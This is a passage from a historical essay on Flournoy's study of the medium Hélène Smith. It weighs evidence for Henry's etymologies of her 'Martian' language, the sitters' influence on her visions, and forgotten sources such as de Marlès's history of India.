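Flournoy had seen this danger before Henry published. He aimed his joke about the learned humorist at etymologies "after the mode of the eighteenth century". Scholars then did not yet have the sound laws, so a resemblance with a good story could pass for proof. Even so, Flournoy welcomed the first attempts Henry sent him privately and gave Henry facts about Smith.

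Part of the problem is that a searcher who tries enough routes from known words to a Martian word will probably find one that fits by accident. If each route has a chance *p* of such a fit and the searcher can try *n* independent routes, the chance that at least one will fit is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, that is about 10 per cent for ten routes and 87 per cent for 200. These figures are invented, but a searcher who uses several languages, a dozen kinds of sound change and free association of ideas can try far more than ten routes.

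Henry sometimes found several possible sources for a single word. For *luné*, "day", he offered *lune*, the moon, as an opposite; *lundi*, Monday, as the day that begins the week; and the first syllable of *lumière*, "light". He remarked that there was plenty of choice, and did not see this as a problem.

Henry derived *tiziné*, "tomorrow", from a Hungarian number by way of two hands and ten fingers. As an exercise, the word can also be derived from the German *Zeit*, "time", which Smith must have met in her lessons. *Zeit* spelled backwards is *tiez*, and dropping the *e* and adding *-iné* gives *tiziné*. The link between "time" and "tomorrow" is closer than many that Henry accepted. There is no reason to believe this derivation, but it uses only steps that he allowed, and it is incompatible with his own. Henry could perhaps have called the word a blend of the two, but then almost nothing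 could have counted against his account.

Henry's method even works on *mèche* and *sûr*, which he made up as examples of names with no reason behind them. French officers eat together in a *mess*, and changing the *s* to *ch* gives *mèche* as a name for a table. *Sûr* reversed is *rus*, which is close to the German *Ruß*, "soot", a traditional ingredient of black ink. These derivations are also illustrations, made by someone who wanted them to work, as Henry wanted his to.

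His book contains accidental evidence of the same kind. Henry had recently published an etymological dictionary of Breton, and he noticed that Martian *toué*, "in", resembled Breton *étouez*, "among". He had no reason to think that Smith knew Breton, so he instead derived *toué* from a form of the Hungarian word for a tree trunk or root, which she might have heard in a sentence about the inside of a plant. The Breton word is much closer in meaning. He also noticed that *misé*, "one", resembled Greek *mia*, but rejected Greek as the source because Smith knew none. If these matches with languages she did not know are coincidences, his Hungarian matches could be too.

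Henry thought the proportions of his results supported his explanation. His chapters contain 109 numbered entries for French, 56 for Hungarian and 24 for German, which seemed right for a gifted child who spoke French, had overheard Hungarian and learned German later. But he had searched French first and had stopped looking whenever he found a source there, so French was bound to have a high count.

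He also expected that the words Smith used often would be the easiest to trace. *Modé*, "mother", which she used fourteen times, fits this expectation because it resembles German *Mutter* and English *mother*. But he could find nothing like *mirâ*, "farewell", which she used twelve times. In desperation he suggested the Malagasy greeting *miarahaba*, which Smith might have seen in a newspaper while France was conquering Madagascar, though he admitted he had no support for the idea.

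The dates when words first appear in the records could have provided another check on Henry's derivations. He explained *aliné*, "forget", as the negative of *ilinée*, "recognized", although *aliné* appears three months earlier. He also derived *atimi*, "happiness", from *adi*, "well", although *atimi* appears before *adi*. He called this kind of objection serious but not decisive, because a word might have existed in Smith's subconscious before she spoke it. That is possible, but it means that no date in the records could prove him wrong.

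### What a fair test would need

A fair test of Henry's derivations would begin with a fixed list of operations, a limit on the number of steps, and a vocabulary that Smith probably knew. Testers would then apply the same procedure to random syllables with the sounds and lengths of Martian words, each paired with a French meaning. A better comparison would keep the real Martian words and shuffle their translations, so that *chiré* might mean "window" and *imâ* "to cross". The testers should not know which pairs were genuine. If they could explain about as many false pairs as true ones, their success with the true ones would not be evidence for Henry's derivations.

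The Hungarian words need a separate control. The tester could count the matches again with a dictionary of Finnish or Basque, languages that Smith had no known chance to hear, in place of the Hungarian one.

Henry's book contains no such comparison, though he had the material for a good one. Flournoy had sent him several texts recorded after Henry had finished his analysis, including a long passage from April 1900 with many new words. If Henry had worked out Smith's habits, he should have been able to match these new words to a shuffled list of their translations more often than chance. Instead he printed the texts in his preface and dismissed them as signs that Martian was degenerating into jargon.

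### Later verdicts and what survives

Brunet, quoting the historian of linguistics Christian Puech, reports that Henry's colleagues regarded his etymologies as the "extra-linguistic fantasy" of a retired scholar. Calling him retired was unfair, because he was only about fifty and his title page still gave his chair at the university.

Brunet also cites a defence by Jean-Jacques Courtine, who wrote about the case in *Linguistique et partages disciplinaires à la charnière des XIXe et XXe siècles*, a collection on Henry that Puech edited in 2004. Courtine argues that such wordplay would be perfectly acceptable within the theory of the Freudian unconscious. Puns and chains of ideas do resemble what Freud found in dreams, which makes Henry's kind of derivation possible but doesn't show that any particular one took place. Unlike Freud, who asked his patients what a dream brought to mind, Henry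 worked from Flournoy's texts and letters and supplied most of the associations himself.

The credible borrowings are the short ones from words Smith is known to have met. *Chiré* and the three titles almost certainly come from French, and *imâ* and *cen* probably come from German, so Flournoy was wrong to suppose she chose every replacement at random. *Lâmi* may come from Hungarian, but a word that short is easy to match, and nobody has shown that her father spoke Hungarian in her hearing.

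Henry wanted to prove much more. He listed only five words as beyond explanation, besides some small grammatical ones, and expected better methods to account for those too. He concluded that people speak only from memory and could not invent a language if they tried. He added that any piece of language a person has once perceived stays in memory, at least subconsciously. But he had already assumed this whenever he credited Smith with knowing a word she might have heard once as a child, so his derivations cannot prove it. Smith probably borrowed a few words, but she could still have made up most of the vocabulary.

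## What the sitters said and how the Martian story changed

The séance records are a firmer starting point than Smith's memory, where Henry looked for the origins of Martian but could check almost nothing. They date both what people said around Smith and what then appeared in her visions, so we can check whether new Martian material followed talk in the room.

### Talk of Mars before the first vision

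In 1892 Smith belonged to Mme N.'s circle. Flournoy had evidence, which he did not describe, that its members had more than once discussed whether people could live on Mars. Reports of canals on the planet had drawn public attention to it. Camille Flammarion, a French astronomer and very popular author, had written in a book on Mars that he hoped people on Earth would one day communicate with its inhabitants. Spiritists admired him because they thought he gave scientific support to their belief that souls are reborn on other planets. Smith knew his name and some of his ideas, and she later thought her own messages might one day make his discoveries look insignificant.

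Flournoy could not show that Smith had read Flammarion or anyone else on inhabited worlds. Flammarion's fame may explain why her visions were set on Mars, but their content suggests that she took little from such books. The visions contain no canals or polar snow. Her Martians hold family parties much like those in Geneva, except that the guests eat from square plates with grooves for the juice and the dancers hold each other by the shoulder. Flournoy compared this Mars to the work of a schoolchild who is told to invent a world as different as possible from ours but changes only the details. Psychologists have since studied this tendency by asking people to draw animals from imaginary planets.

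The talk of 1892 does not explain the timing either, because more than two years passed before the first Martian vision on record. Flournoy found a more immediate cause in the minutes of 25 November 1894. Smith felt she was arriving at a distant star, and before anyone had named it, raps on the table spelled out "Lemaître, that which you have so long desired!" Lemaître did not understand until another sitter, M. S., reminded him that he had once said it would be very interesting to know what was happening on other planets. M. S. had attended Smith's séances regularly since that conversation, and Flournoy thought she had heard of the wish through him.

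Lemaître put this explanation in his report of the séance, so it does not depend on anyone's memory years later. But nobody recorded M. S. repeating the remark to Smith, and the message would have fitted many other wishes. The date of the remark is also uncertain. Lemaître's note refers to both "last summer" and "last year", and Cifali takes him to mean the summer of 1893. That would be before he met Smith in March 1894 and more than a year before the vision.

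### How a dead pupil came to live on Mars

Lemaître held his first séance with Smith on 28 October 1894, and nothing in it concerned Mars. One of his guests was a widow whom Flournoy calls Mme Mirbel. She had a serious eye disease, and her only son, Alexis, a pupil of Lemaître's, had died at seventeen. Smith described a young man whom the sitters easily recognized as Alexis. An old man called Raspail accompanied him and prescribed a treatment for Mme Mirbel's eyes.

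Mme Mirbel came again on 25 November. After describing the Martian carriages and houses, Smith saw a large hall where Raspail was lecturing, with Alexis in the front row. Alexis reproached his mother, through raps, for not following the prescription. Flournoy pointed out that the hall had nothing Martian about it and that Alexis had no reason to be there, since he had spoken to his mother a month earlier without any planet being involved. He concluded that Smith had prepared a vision of another world for Lemaître, but that Mme Mirbel's presence had reminded her of the previous séance. He thought the hall connected the two, as a dream connects unrelated memories.

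Most people forget a muddle like this when they wake up. But the sitters told Smith what she had said and commented on it, and she believed she had received a revelation. This gave her a reason to make sense of the muddle, and Alexis stayed on Mars in her story.

When the Martian romance resumed on 2 February 1896, Raspail had disappeared from it. Flournoy thought this was probably because Mme Mirbel had never used Raspail's treatment. Alexis had been reborn on Mars and no longer understood French. Smith took on his role for about ten minutes, caressing his weeping mother's hands and consoling her in Martian, which she could not understand. His rebirth created a difficulty for the spiritists, because if he was living on Mars, he could not also enter a medium on Earth.

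By November Alexis had died on Mars as well, which removed the difficulty. It also meant he could translate, because spiritists believed that a soul between lives remembers all its earlier languages. The translator Esenale first appeared on 2 November 1896 as a dead Martian with no stated connection to Alexis. Mme Mirbel attended the next séance, on 8 November, and Leopold, answering the sitters' questions, identified Esenale as her son. Flournoy could not tell whether this had been planned from the beginning, but he thought it more likely that the mother's presence and the questions had produced the idea on the spot.

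Leopold returned to the subject unprompted on 12 September 1897. He explained that when Alexis first addressed his mother, he had only just left his body and could still speak French, but that he had since lost it. This is hard to reconcile with the ten months Esenale had by then spent translating into French. Still, Smith or some hidden part of her was evidently going back over old séances and trying to remove the contradictions.

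### From speech to translation to writing

The first spoken Martian came at the séance of 2 February 1896, and most of it was probably meaningless. The first words with known meanings, the three titles and *kin't'che*, "four", came afterwards, over tea, when Smith slipped back into Martian while apparently believing she was speaking French. According to Lemaître's minutes, which Cifali prints, he asked her who had been at a séance the previous Wednesday and how many people had been there. He chose these questions because he already knew the answers. Flournoy suspected that real Martian began at this moment, with Smith distorting some French words because the sitters plainly wanted to know what her Martian words meant.

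The translations also followed a request. In September 1896 Smith noted down the sentence about Astané's house, and the sitters waited nearly a month for someone to explain it. Flournoy then tried what he called a "disguised suggestion", a letter asking Leopold for the meaning, which reached Smith on 20 October. Two days later her hand wrote eighteen lines of verse, signed by Leopold, with instructions for Flournoy on how to call on Esenale. He followed them on 2 November and got the first translation. This is the clearest link between a request and a new development in the Martian story, because both are dated and the reply directly answers the letter.

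Martian writing took eighteen months to appear. At the séance of 16 February 1896, Smith was astonished to see a sitter using a pencil, and Flournoy remarked in his summary how clearly the idea of a special Martian way of writing had emerged. Lemaître's minutes include more of what the sitters did. Smith had made the first remark about Martian writing, but the sitters pressed her to produce it. They asked her to show them how one should write, gave her several pencils and a pen dipped in ink, and insisted when she refused.

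Trance messages then promised Martian writing several times. On 20 June 1897 Smith asked an invisible Martian for a pointed ring to write with. One of the sitters had small pens like this that fitted on the fingertip, and Smith may well have seen them. She tried one three days later and threw it away. On 3 August she saw strange characters floating around her desk for ten or fifteen minutes. She wrote Martian for the first time on 22 August, with an ordinary pencil.

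### Flournoy argues against Martian

By 1898 Flournoy was tired of the Martian romance. He believed he understood the language, and new texts came slowly and varied little. He decided to see what would happen if he attacked Smith's belief in it.

Flournoy first put his case to Leopold on 13 February 1898, while Smith was in a deep trance. He said that Martian came from Earth, and cited its French pronunciation of *ch* and its use of one word for both meanings of *le*. Leopold disagreed with emphatic gestures and answered that there were more extraordinary things. Flournoy found no trace of this argument in the later texts.

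Some months later, on 6 October, Flournoy visited Smith and raised some general objections with her while she was awake. She replied that if the visions were Martian, the language that came with them must be Martian too, and that either spirits or clairvoyance could have brought her the knowledge. She did not insist that the messages came from Mars, as long as he admitted that they came from outside her. She said she had never felt the slightest sign of the hidden mental work he attributed to her.

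Smith spent the evening of 16 October at Flournoy's house after a séance, and he argued with her for more than an hour. He went through the resemblances between Martian and French. He said that because Mars has a different length of year and force of gravity, its people, plants and buildings should differ from ours in size and proportion. He added that Mars probably had many languages, so it was a remarkable coincidence that Esenale spoke one so close to French, and that the Oriental scenery matched Smith's own taste. Smith listened with interest and sometimes seemed disconcerted, but she always answered that science is not infallible and that no scientist had been to Mars. Flournoy conceded that only a voyage there could settle the matter. They parted good friends, but he thought he had achieved nothing.

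### The ultra-Martian vision

Seventeen days later, on 2 November, Smith was getting ready to sew at about a quarter past six in the morning when her lamp seemed to go out and an invisible arm took her by the waist. A Martian named Ramié appeared and showed her a place where the people were no more than three feet tall. They had noses like beans and hands ten inches long, with black nails. They lived in low cabins without windows or doors, each with a tunnel into the ground, and she could see no trees or greenery. One of them spoke, and Smith wrote down sixteen words.

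Flournoy called this world and its language ultra-Martian. Leopold placed it on one of the smaller planets. Flournoy thought a moon of Mars would suit the story better, because Ramié had described the ultra-Martian world as very near his own.

On 18 December, Astané, speaking through Smith, translated each ultra-Martian word into Martian, and Esenale then translated the Martian into French. In English, the words are branch, green, a man's name, sacred, in, a girl's name, badly, entered, under, basket, blue, an animal's name, hidden, sick, sad, weeps. Flournoy guessed that a little girl might be weeping because a man had hurt a sacred animal, but he admitted that nobody could know. It was also unclear where a green branch could have come from in a world without vegetation.

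He matched the new world with his objections of 16 October:

| Objection | What followed | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| People and houses should have other proportions | Dwarfs with heads twice as wide as they were high, and houses to match | Strong |
| The scenery imitates Earth, with Oriental colours | Bare ground and crude cabins | Fairly strong |
| Mars should have several languages | A second language, though from a neighbouring world | Fairly strong |
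| Martian has too many *i*'s and *e*'s | Mostly *a*'s | Strong |
| Martian has the French *ch* | No *ch* | Weak |
| Martian has French word order | An order that makes the text unintelligible | Strong |

The change in vowels is the easiest to check. In Flournoy's count of the earlier Martian, *i* and sounded *e* made up 73 per cent of the vowels. In the sixteen ultra-Martian words, they make up 10 of the 29 vowels, or 34 per cent, and *a* makes up 17 of the 29.

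The missing *ch* means much less. Text 37, which is in ordinary Martian, has fifteen words and no *ch*, so the absence of *ch* from sixteen words could easily be chance. Flournoy later listed *ch* among the objections he made in October, but his summary of that conversation does not mention it. He had certainly raised it with Leopold in February, in the argument he thought had no effect.

The new language also changed in a way Flournoy had not asked for. Fifteen of the sixteen words end in a consonant, such as *bak*, *top* and *sakam*, although Martian words seldom do. Smith may have wanted a harsher language in general, and some of the changes he had asked for may be side effects of that.

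The word order shows how little the inventor understood about grammar. Languages that do not follow French order have rules of their own, and Smith could have borrowed some from her German lessons. Flournoy concluded that the inventor had noticed his complaint about French order but, not knowing what syntax was, could only replace it with chaos. Even so, *bak sanak* ("branch green") and *issem tanak* ("basket blue") put the colour after the noun, as in French. The inventor left out the articles, but apart from the three names, each word still translates as a single French word.

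Smith did not correct Martian. Text 37, written the following March, follows French as closely as before. Flournoy thought that a correction would have amounted to an admission, so the inventor left Martian alone and added another world beyond Mars. Ultra-Martian may not have been a language in the sense that Martian was. None of its sixteen words occurs twice, so nobody can check whether they had stable meanings.

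### What the October argument can prove

Flournoy believed this result "brilliantly" confirmed that suggestion had produced the whole Martian cycle. It does make an extraterrestrial source harder to believe, because a real neighbouring world would be unlikely to appear in Smith's visions within three weeks of Flournoy's complaints and to differ from Mars in just the ways he had mentioned.

But this was a single case without a control. Nobody knows what Smith would have produced that autumn if Flournoy had kept quiet, and the Martian romance had already acquired new characters and a script without any such criticism. He also matched his objections to her visions afterwards, using his own summary of the conversation, which he published when he already knew the result. He could have tested this better by writing down a dozen objections beforehand, telling Smith only half of them, and leaving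 the list with someone who would later compare both halves with her visions.

Flournoy saw signs of preparation for the ultra-Martian vision in a text of 27 October, in which Ramié introduces himself and promises to tell Smith much about "Espénié". The text is weak evidence of preparation, because Astané had called his own world Espénié since December 1896, and Esenale translated the text only on 18 December, after the vision it supposedly announced.

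Flournoy believed that a hidden part of Smith made Martian, and that Leopold was such a part. If so, arguing with Leopold should have been the most direct way to reach the inventor, but the attempt in February failed. The objections seemed to take effect only when Smith heard them awake and could remember them. Flournoy supposed that they had sunk from her waking mind into deeper layers, but a simpler explanation is that she thought about them herself. The comparison doesn't settle the question, because the October discussion was also much longer and more detailed than the February one. The changes fit deliberate invention at least as well as unconscious invention.

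### Uranus and the Moon

After Flournoy's book appeared, Smith stopped admitting him to her séances, but she continued to describe new worlds. Flournoy (1902), in *Nouvelles observations sur un cas de somnambulisme avec glossolalie*, described romances set on Uranus and the Moon. According to Psi Encyclopedia, he relied on reports from Lemaître and other sitters, and explained the new romances as he had the old ones. Rosenberg adds that each new romance came with a new language and writing system.

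Ultra-Martian also had a script, whose signs stood for ideas rather than sounds. In October 1898, Flournoy had explained to Smith how closely Martian resembled French and had gone over how its letters worked. A script without an alphabet would be a good way to avoid that kind of criticism, but nobody has shown that she adopted it for that reason.

The later languages are weaker evidence for suggestion than ultra-Martian is, because Flournoy did not hear them and Smith could by then read his whole analysis in print. He had predicted in his book that, with some encouragement, she might develop several languages, and he described another ultra-Martian language as already growing in her subconscious. She may have been following his forecast when more languages appeared.

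### Did the questions create the language?

Cifali suggested that the questioners created Martian. She based this on seven notebooks, kept by Lemaître's descendants, which contain his minutes of about sixty séances between October 1894 and May 1901. Flournoy had published only summaries and extracts from them, and the number and persistence of the questions surprised Cifali.

One of Cifali's examples comes from 26 May 1895, eight months before Smith's first Martian. The table spelled out "Koos oluu opoq unly". The sitters asked whether this was Hungarian, whether they had heard three words so far, and whether the sentence had a meaning, and each time the answer was yes. Cifali argues that Smith learned from such questions what her educated visitors expected of a language. Her Indian speech was melodious, but she never gave a literal translation of it. Martian, which came later, had separate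 words that she could translate one by one. Smith was thinking of her audience. In the trance of 2 February 1896, she said she must tell the sitters the whole story because it would interest them.

In the spring of 1897, Lemaître published an article comparing Smith's first Martian to the languages that children make up for fun. Cifali also believes that he wrote it during the break in the séances in 1896, that Smith read it at about that time, and that she then set out to prove him wrong by producing a proper language with words and translations. If so, Smith had already responded to criticism two years before the argument with Flournoy. But Cifali dates the writing to 1896 mainly because the article doesn't mention later Martian, and she gives no direct evidence that Smith read it. Flournoy's letter to Leopold is enough to explain why the translations began when they did.

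She is also unfair to Flournoy when she claims that he took no account of suggestion. He described the whole Martian cycle as a product of suggestions from the people around Smith and from Smith herself. But he played down his own part, giving Lemaître's chance remark several pages while often reducing the questioning at a séance to a line or two.

The sitters' questions did not determine everything Smith said. During the funeral-pyre scene of 10 March 1895, they asked whether she was on the edge of a precipice, and the answer was no. On 2 February 1896, while she was in trance, Flournoy told her that after she woke she would remember the Martian words and their meaning when he gave a signal. He repeated the signal several times without result.

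The sitters also asked questions when Flournoy was absent. On 19 November 1896, without him there, Smith was awake and laughing with the sitters when she saw Astané in Oriental dress, bowing to a woman she thought she had seen before. The sitters asked who the woman was, and someone suggested Simandini. By the end of the evening, answers given through the table had confirmed that Astané was an Indian sorcerer of Simandini's time, reborn on Mars. The sitters had helped to create a character shared by the Martian and Indian romances.

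Cifali concludes that Smith's languages lasted only as long as the observation that prompted them. They continued after Flournoy was excluded, but this does not refute Cifali, because Lemaître was still taking minutes in 1901. Testing her conclusion would require records of what Smith produced when nobody was waiting for it. The closest evidence is from the visions Smith had alone at home, but she kept paper and pencil within reach and sent Flournoy notes on them.

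## Tracing the Indian story and other material to forgotten sources

The sitters' questions can explain why Smith produced translations and a script, but not how she came to name an obscure Indian prince. To find that out, Flournoy had to search libraries and write to historians. His findings seldom meet both requirements for cryptomnesia, a close match and evidence that Smith had come across the source. Stevenson adds a third requirement, that the subject can be assumed to be honest. This matters because a match between two texts looks the same whether the borrower forgot the source or hid it.

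### The search for Sivrouka

In the spring of 1895 Leopold slowly spelled out the names Kanara, Sivrouka and Simandini, with the date 1401. The sitters searched their reference books. One book connected Kanara with the Malabar coast but had nothing on the other names. A geography listed a hill, a river and a small town called Tchandraguiri. The town's citadel looked like the fortress in Smith's visions, but it dated only from 1510 and stood far from Kanara.

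The specialists were no more help. One professor of history showed Flournoy a large bookcase of works on India, all about the north. Another scholar thought Sivrouka an improbable name for an Indian. A third, who had seen Smith's texts, pointed out that some of her scenes took place in Madras, which did not exist in 1401. He considered whether the story came from a novel, but he knew of none that fitted, and two details made him doubt it. A novelist who cared about local colour would have used the everyday title *naïk* for the prince instead of the Sanskrit *Nayaka*, and would not have let a wife address her husband by his name.

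Flournoy then came across the prince by accident in de Marlès's six-volume history of India, published in Paris in 1828. Two short passages in it contained most of what Leopold had dictated.

| Detail | Smith's séances | De Marlès |
|---|---|---|
| Prince | Sivrouka Nayaka | Sivrouka Nayaca |
| Fortress | Tchadraguiri | Tchandraguiri |
| Date of building | 1401 | 1401 |
| Province | Kanara | Kanara |
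| Site | A hill | The name means "Mountain of the Moon" |
| Local women | "Good looking" | Said to be the most beautiful in India |
| Prince's religion | His wife prays before a Buddhist image | He belonged to the Jain sect |
| Simandini, her Arab father, her servant Adèl and her monkey Mitidja | Central to the story | Absent |

The names and the date match very well, but the plot matches poorly. Flournoy supposed that Smith's imagination had gathered her other memories of the East around Sivrouka. She could have learned about the burning of widows, the prostrations and the palace gardens from school recitations, newspapers and engravings, as almost anyone in Geneva could.

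Leopold spelled two names differently from de Marlès, using a *k* in *Nayaka* and leaving the *n* out of *Tchandraguiri*. Flournoy attributed the *k* to the ending of *Sivrouka*, which sounds the same, and warned against treating hidden memories as perfect photographs. Both differences could also have come from hearing the names read aloud, since *c* and *k* sound alike here and *an* is a single nasal vowel in French.

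### Why a doubtful detail is good evidence

The French Indologist Auguste Barth looked up de Marlès's book in Paris and wrote that nobody could have done worse, even in 1828. De Marlès gave no source for Sivrouka, and his volume on the period mentioned neither the prince nor the fortress. Barth allowed that the book might still contain something of value. He also told Flournoy of another Tchandraguiri, in South Kanara, with an inscription from about the right time. But inscriptions from the region did not mention Sivrouka. A professor in Liège searched two older English works for Flournoy and found nothing. Flournoy could not get hold of the translated Persian history that he thought de Marlès had used.

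The poor reputation of de Marlès's book strengthens the case that Smith borrowed from it. Two pupils who give the same correct answer may have worked it out separately, but if they give the same strange wrong answer, one probably copied from the other or both copied from a third. Specialists had objected to the name Sivrouka and to the form *Nayaka* before anyone knew of de Marlès, and both appear in his book. Smith could have found this prince in very few books, whereas she could have found a well-known king with his correct dates in many.

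The argument requires only that the details were hard to find elsewhere, so it can hold even if de Marlès was right. This matters because mistaken assumptions about errors have misled researchers before, as in the case of Abraham Florentine's age. The argument also shows only that Smith's details and de Marlès's had a common origin. She may have met the names in an older work that he had used, or in a magazine or schoolbook that had copied from him. A copied passage would have been much easier to come across in Geneva than his six volumes, but Flournoy did not find one.

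A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how a close match can make borrowing probable even if the source was unlikely to have reached Smith. Suppose that, if she made everything up, her chance of hitting on the prince's name was 1 in 10,000, on the fortress 1 in 100 and on the date 1 in 100. The chance of all three is then 1 in 100 million. Suppose also that, if the names came from de Marlès, the chance of their surviving as well as they did was 1 in 10. The match is then 10 million times more likely if she borrowed than if she invented. If the chance of the passage ever having reached her, judged before anyone saw the match, was only 1 in 10,000, multiplying the two gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of borrowing.

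Those odds favor borrowing too heavily, because Flournoy would have accepted any other prince whose details fitted just as readily. If the histories of India contained 100 princes with a fortress and a date, a lucky match would be 100 times more likely and the odds would drop to about 10 to 1. Borrowing would still be the more likely explanation. The real match also has an important advantage over Henry's etymologies, because the name *Sivrouka* is the same in the story and the source, and Flournoy didn't need a chain of puns and altered sounds to connect them.

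### The missing route

Flournoy admitted that he did not know where, when or how Smith could have come across the passage. He knew of only two copies of the book in Geneva, both covered in dust. One belonged to a private reading society that neither Smith's family nor their friends had joined. The other was in the Public Library, where readers rarely asked for it. Smith searched her memory but could not recall the book. She said she had never studied Indian history and had not heard of de Marlès until she learned of Flournoy's suspicion, which exasperated her.

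Flournoy agreed that it was wisest to leave the matter open. If he had to choose, "extravagance for extravagance", he preferred an explanation that needed only natural causes. He suggested that someone might have read passages aloud in Smith's hearing when she was young. Psi Encyclopedia reports that Charles Richet, a French physiologist, later objected to a similar gap in the account of how material from a Sanskrit grammar got into her Indian speech.

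Smith's denial is weak evidence, because she would probably have denied knowing the book whether she had forgotten it or used it on purpose. The Public Library's copy was dusty, but anyone looking for impressive Indian names could have asked for it. The match between her story and de Marlès's book does not rule out deliberate use. Researchers can retrain a language model without a given text to measure counterfactual memorization, but nobody could test what Smith would have said if she had never encountered de Marlès.

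Spiritists drew a different conclusion from such gaps. The Russian spiritist Alexander Aksakoff discovered that a message rapped out at a séance was already in a printed book that the medium was unlikely to have seen. He accepted that the message came from the book but refused to believe that it had come by natural means, declaring, "I believe it was by some occult process." Flournoy said he found this so frank that he would borrow the statement for Smith and de Marlès, swapping only the words "natural" and "occult".

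Flournoy then considered occult explanations. Leopold might have read de Marlès's volume while it was closed, an unknown reader might have sent the passage to Smith by telepathy, or a spirit might have played a joke. He also asked why, if Smith really remembered her life as Simandini, her memories matched de Marlès's choice of facts and his spelling.

Reincarnation is the weakest explanation here, because a princess who remembered her husband would hardly need a bad French history to know his name and the date of his fortress. Clairvoyance is harder to exclude, since a medium who could read a closed book would produce the same match as one who had read it in the ordinary way. Flournoy thought that people could settle such cases only by personal taste, but he conceded too much. People often take in things from books and conversation and forget where they learned them, whereas Aksakoff had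 only assumed that someone could read a closed book.

The Geneva spiritists answered Flournoy in 1901 with a volume that Goldsmith describes as a strident attack. Flournoy replied to their objections one by one that June in a weekly paper. He complained mainly that they claimed scientific proof of spirits while rejecting scientific method. He argued only that Smith's case gave no reason to believe in spirits, and did not claim to have disproved their existence.

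### Four Arabic words

Simandini was supposed to have spoken Arabic until she was eighteen, but Smith never spoke it in her trances. She wrote it once, on 27 October 1895. She saw tents in a desert and a group of Arabs, who according to the table included Simandini's father. He showed her what she called a pretty little sketch, which nobody else could see. She copied it slowly and carefully, looking up at it repeatedly, and drew four Arabic words meaning "the little from the friend is much".

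Smith drew the Arabic characters from left to right, although Arabic is written from right to left, and she did not pronounce them. Flournoy concluded that she had once seen the sentence and remembered it as a picture, without sound or meaning. He pointed out that she had had five years of Arabian visions in which to use any other Arabic she knew.

When Flournoy published the sentence in 1900, he had no source for it. He later found the identical sentence written in a book that belonged to a physician in Geneva, where Smith lived, and he thought she had probably seen it there. This match is better than the de Marlès one because the whole sentence agrees and Flournoy had said what kind of source to expect before he found one. But Smith could have seen the sentence elsewhere, since it sounds like a proverb and her father had once lived in Algeria.

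### The queen and the magician

Flournoy knew how Smith might have encountered a source for the Royal romance, but that source explains much less. In 1892 or 1893 a sitter, Mme B., showed Smith an engraving from *Memoirs of a Physician*, Alexandre Dumas's novel about Cagliostro. It showed the decanter scene, where Cagliostro, under his other name of Balsamo, meets the young Marie Antoinette. Smith had just finished a séance, and Flournoy thought she was especially open to suggestion at such times. Mme B. also proposed that Smith had been Cagliostro's wife, Lorenza Feliciani, and Smith believed it for a time. Messages from the séance table never confirmed this, and on 30 January 1894 one said that she had been Marie Antoinette.

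Flournoy strongly suspected that the engraving was the source of both Smith's queen and Leopold. His best evidence is that it shows Cagliostro and Marie Antoinette together, as Smith's story does. But both were famous and appeared often in French books and conversation. The engraving may have prompted the choice of roles, but it cannot have supplied the suppers, the courtiers and the gossip from Versailles.

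Smith's mistakes suggest that she knew Marie Antoinette from stories and not from documents. The queen's handwriting was angular and hard to read, but Smith's version was round, slanting and more regular than Smith's normal hand. She wrote *enfans* and *étois*, but those spellings were common in the eighteenth century. Her accent sounded more English than Austrian. At one sitting she comforted a guest whom she took for the Princesse de Lamballe. Leopold said the scene repeated the queen's last evening alive, but a mob had killed the princess more than a year before the queen's execution.

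Some of the material came from the dinners at which Smith played the queen. Early on, she accepted a cigarette from a sitter. The guests remarked that this was historically wrong, and at later sittings she seemed not to know what cigarettes were and took imaginary snuff instead, which made her sneeze.

One song in the Royal romance can be traced to an earlier, dated version by Smith herself. On 1 December 1897, at home with her mother, she heard a melody and wrote down the words of a song addressed to some children. She sent Flournoy an account the next day. Some months later she sang the song as the queen, with identical words, while a sitter improvised at the piano. She may have reread or rehearsed the words in the meantime, but the performance shows that she could bring an exact text into a trance, as Flournoy's theory required.

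### What Smith's mother knew

At Flournoy's first séance, Smith had astonished him with a vision of two dark-haired young women who looked alike and wore wedding dresses. She then produced a name in pieces, from "An" through "Dan" and "Ran" to "Dandiran". Flournoy's mother and her sister had married on the same day in 1853, and the sister's husband was a M. Dandiran. Smith also saw the aunt happy among a crowd of pretty children, but the aunt had died young and childless.

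Flournoy noticed that the revelations about his family all came in his first six séances with Smith, with none in the next five years. They all concerned his mother's relatives during two short periods, and all were outward facts that many people in a small city would have known. He therefore wrote to Dandiran, by then a professor in Lausanne, to ask whether the two families had ever had any connection. The next day Dandiran remembered Smith's mother, who had worked as a young dressmaker for his mother and aunt before she married a Hungarian.

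Smith's mother readily confirmed the story. She had been in touch with Flournoy's mother's family during just the two periods that appeared in the visions, and had lived abroad in between. Smith was not yet born during the first period and was five or six during the second. Nobody could show that her mother had told her about the double wedding, but people do tell their children such things. The gap is the strongest part of the evidence, because a spirit who knew the family would have had no reason to skip the years when Smith's mother was away. Psi Encyclopedia is more cautious than Flournoy and attributes at least part of the information to the connection between the families.

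The case of Mlle Vignier, Dandiran's aunt, supports him further. On 3 March 1895 Smith saw an old woman with a hooked nose, three teeth and a mocking smile. She then knelt before a portrait of Flournoy's mother and stammered that she had liked it very much but had never liked "the other one". Flournoy did not understand the scene. Another sitter's mother, who had known Mlle Vignier only slightly, described an ill-natured woman with a stammer, a hooked nose and three projecting teeth. Dandiran, who had known her well, explained that a painter had made portraits of Flournoy's mother and her sister when they became engaged. Mlle Vignier had thought the mother's portrait excellent but disliked the sister's.

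He also corrected Smith's description of his aunt. She had been lively but not malicious, her eyes were large and wide-set rather than small and close together, and she always wore gold eyeglasses, which Smith had left out. Smith's description resembled the impression that Mlle Vignier made on people outside the family, including their mistake about her character. A dressmaker's memories of her would have about this mixture of accuracy and error.

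Flournoy was less careful with a message for Mme Mirbel, the widow whose son had become the translator Esenale. Smith smelled sulphur and described a quarryman called Jean. Mme Mirbel recognized him as a workman from her father's quarries who had been fond of her when she was a child. She had hardly thought of him for twenty years. Flournoy attributed the vision to Mme Mirbel's memories but did not know how they had reached Smith, and he was willing to consider that telepathy had conveyed them at an earlier séance. Mme Mirbel had often sat with Smith, so a simpler explanation is that she had mentioned Jean in conversation, though nobody recorded her doing so.

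### The syndic and the priest

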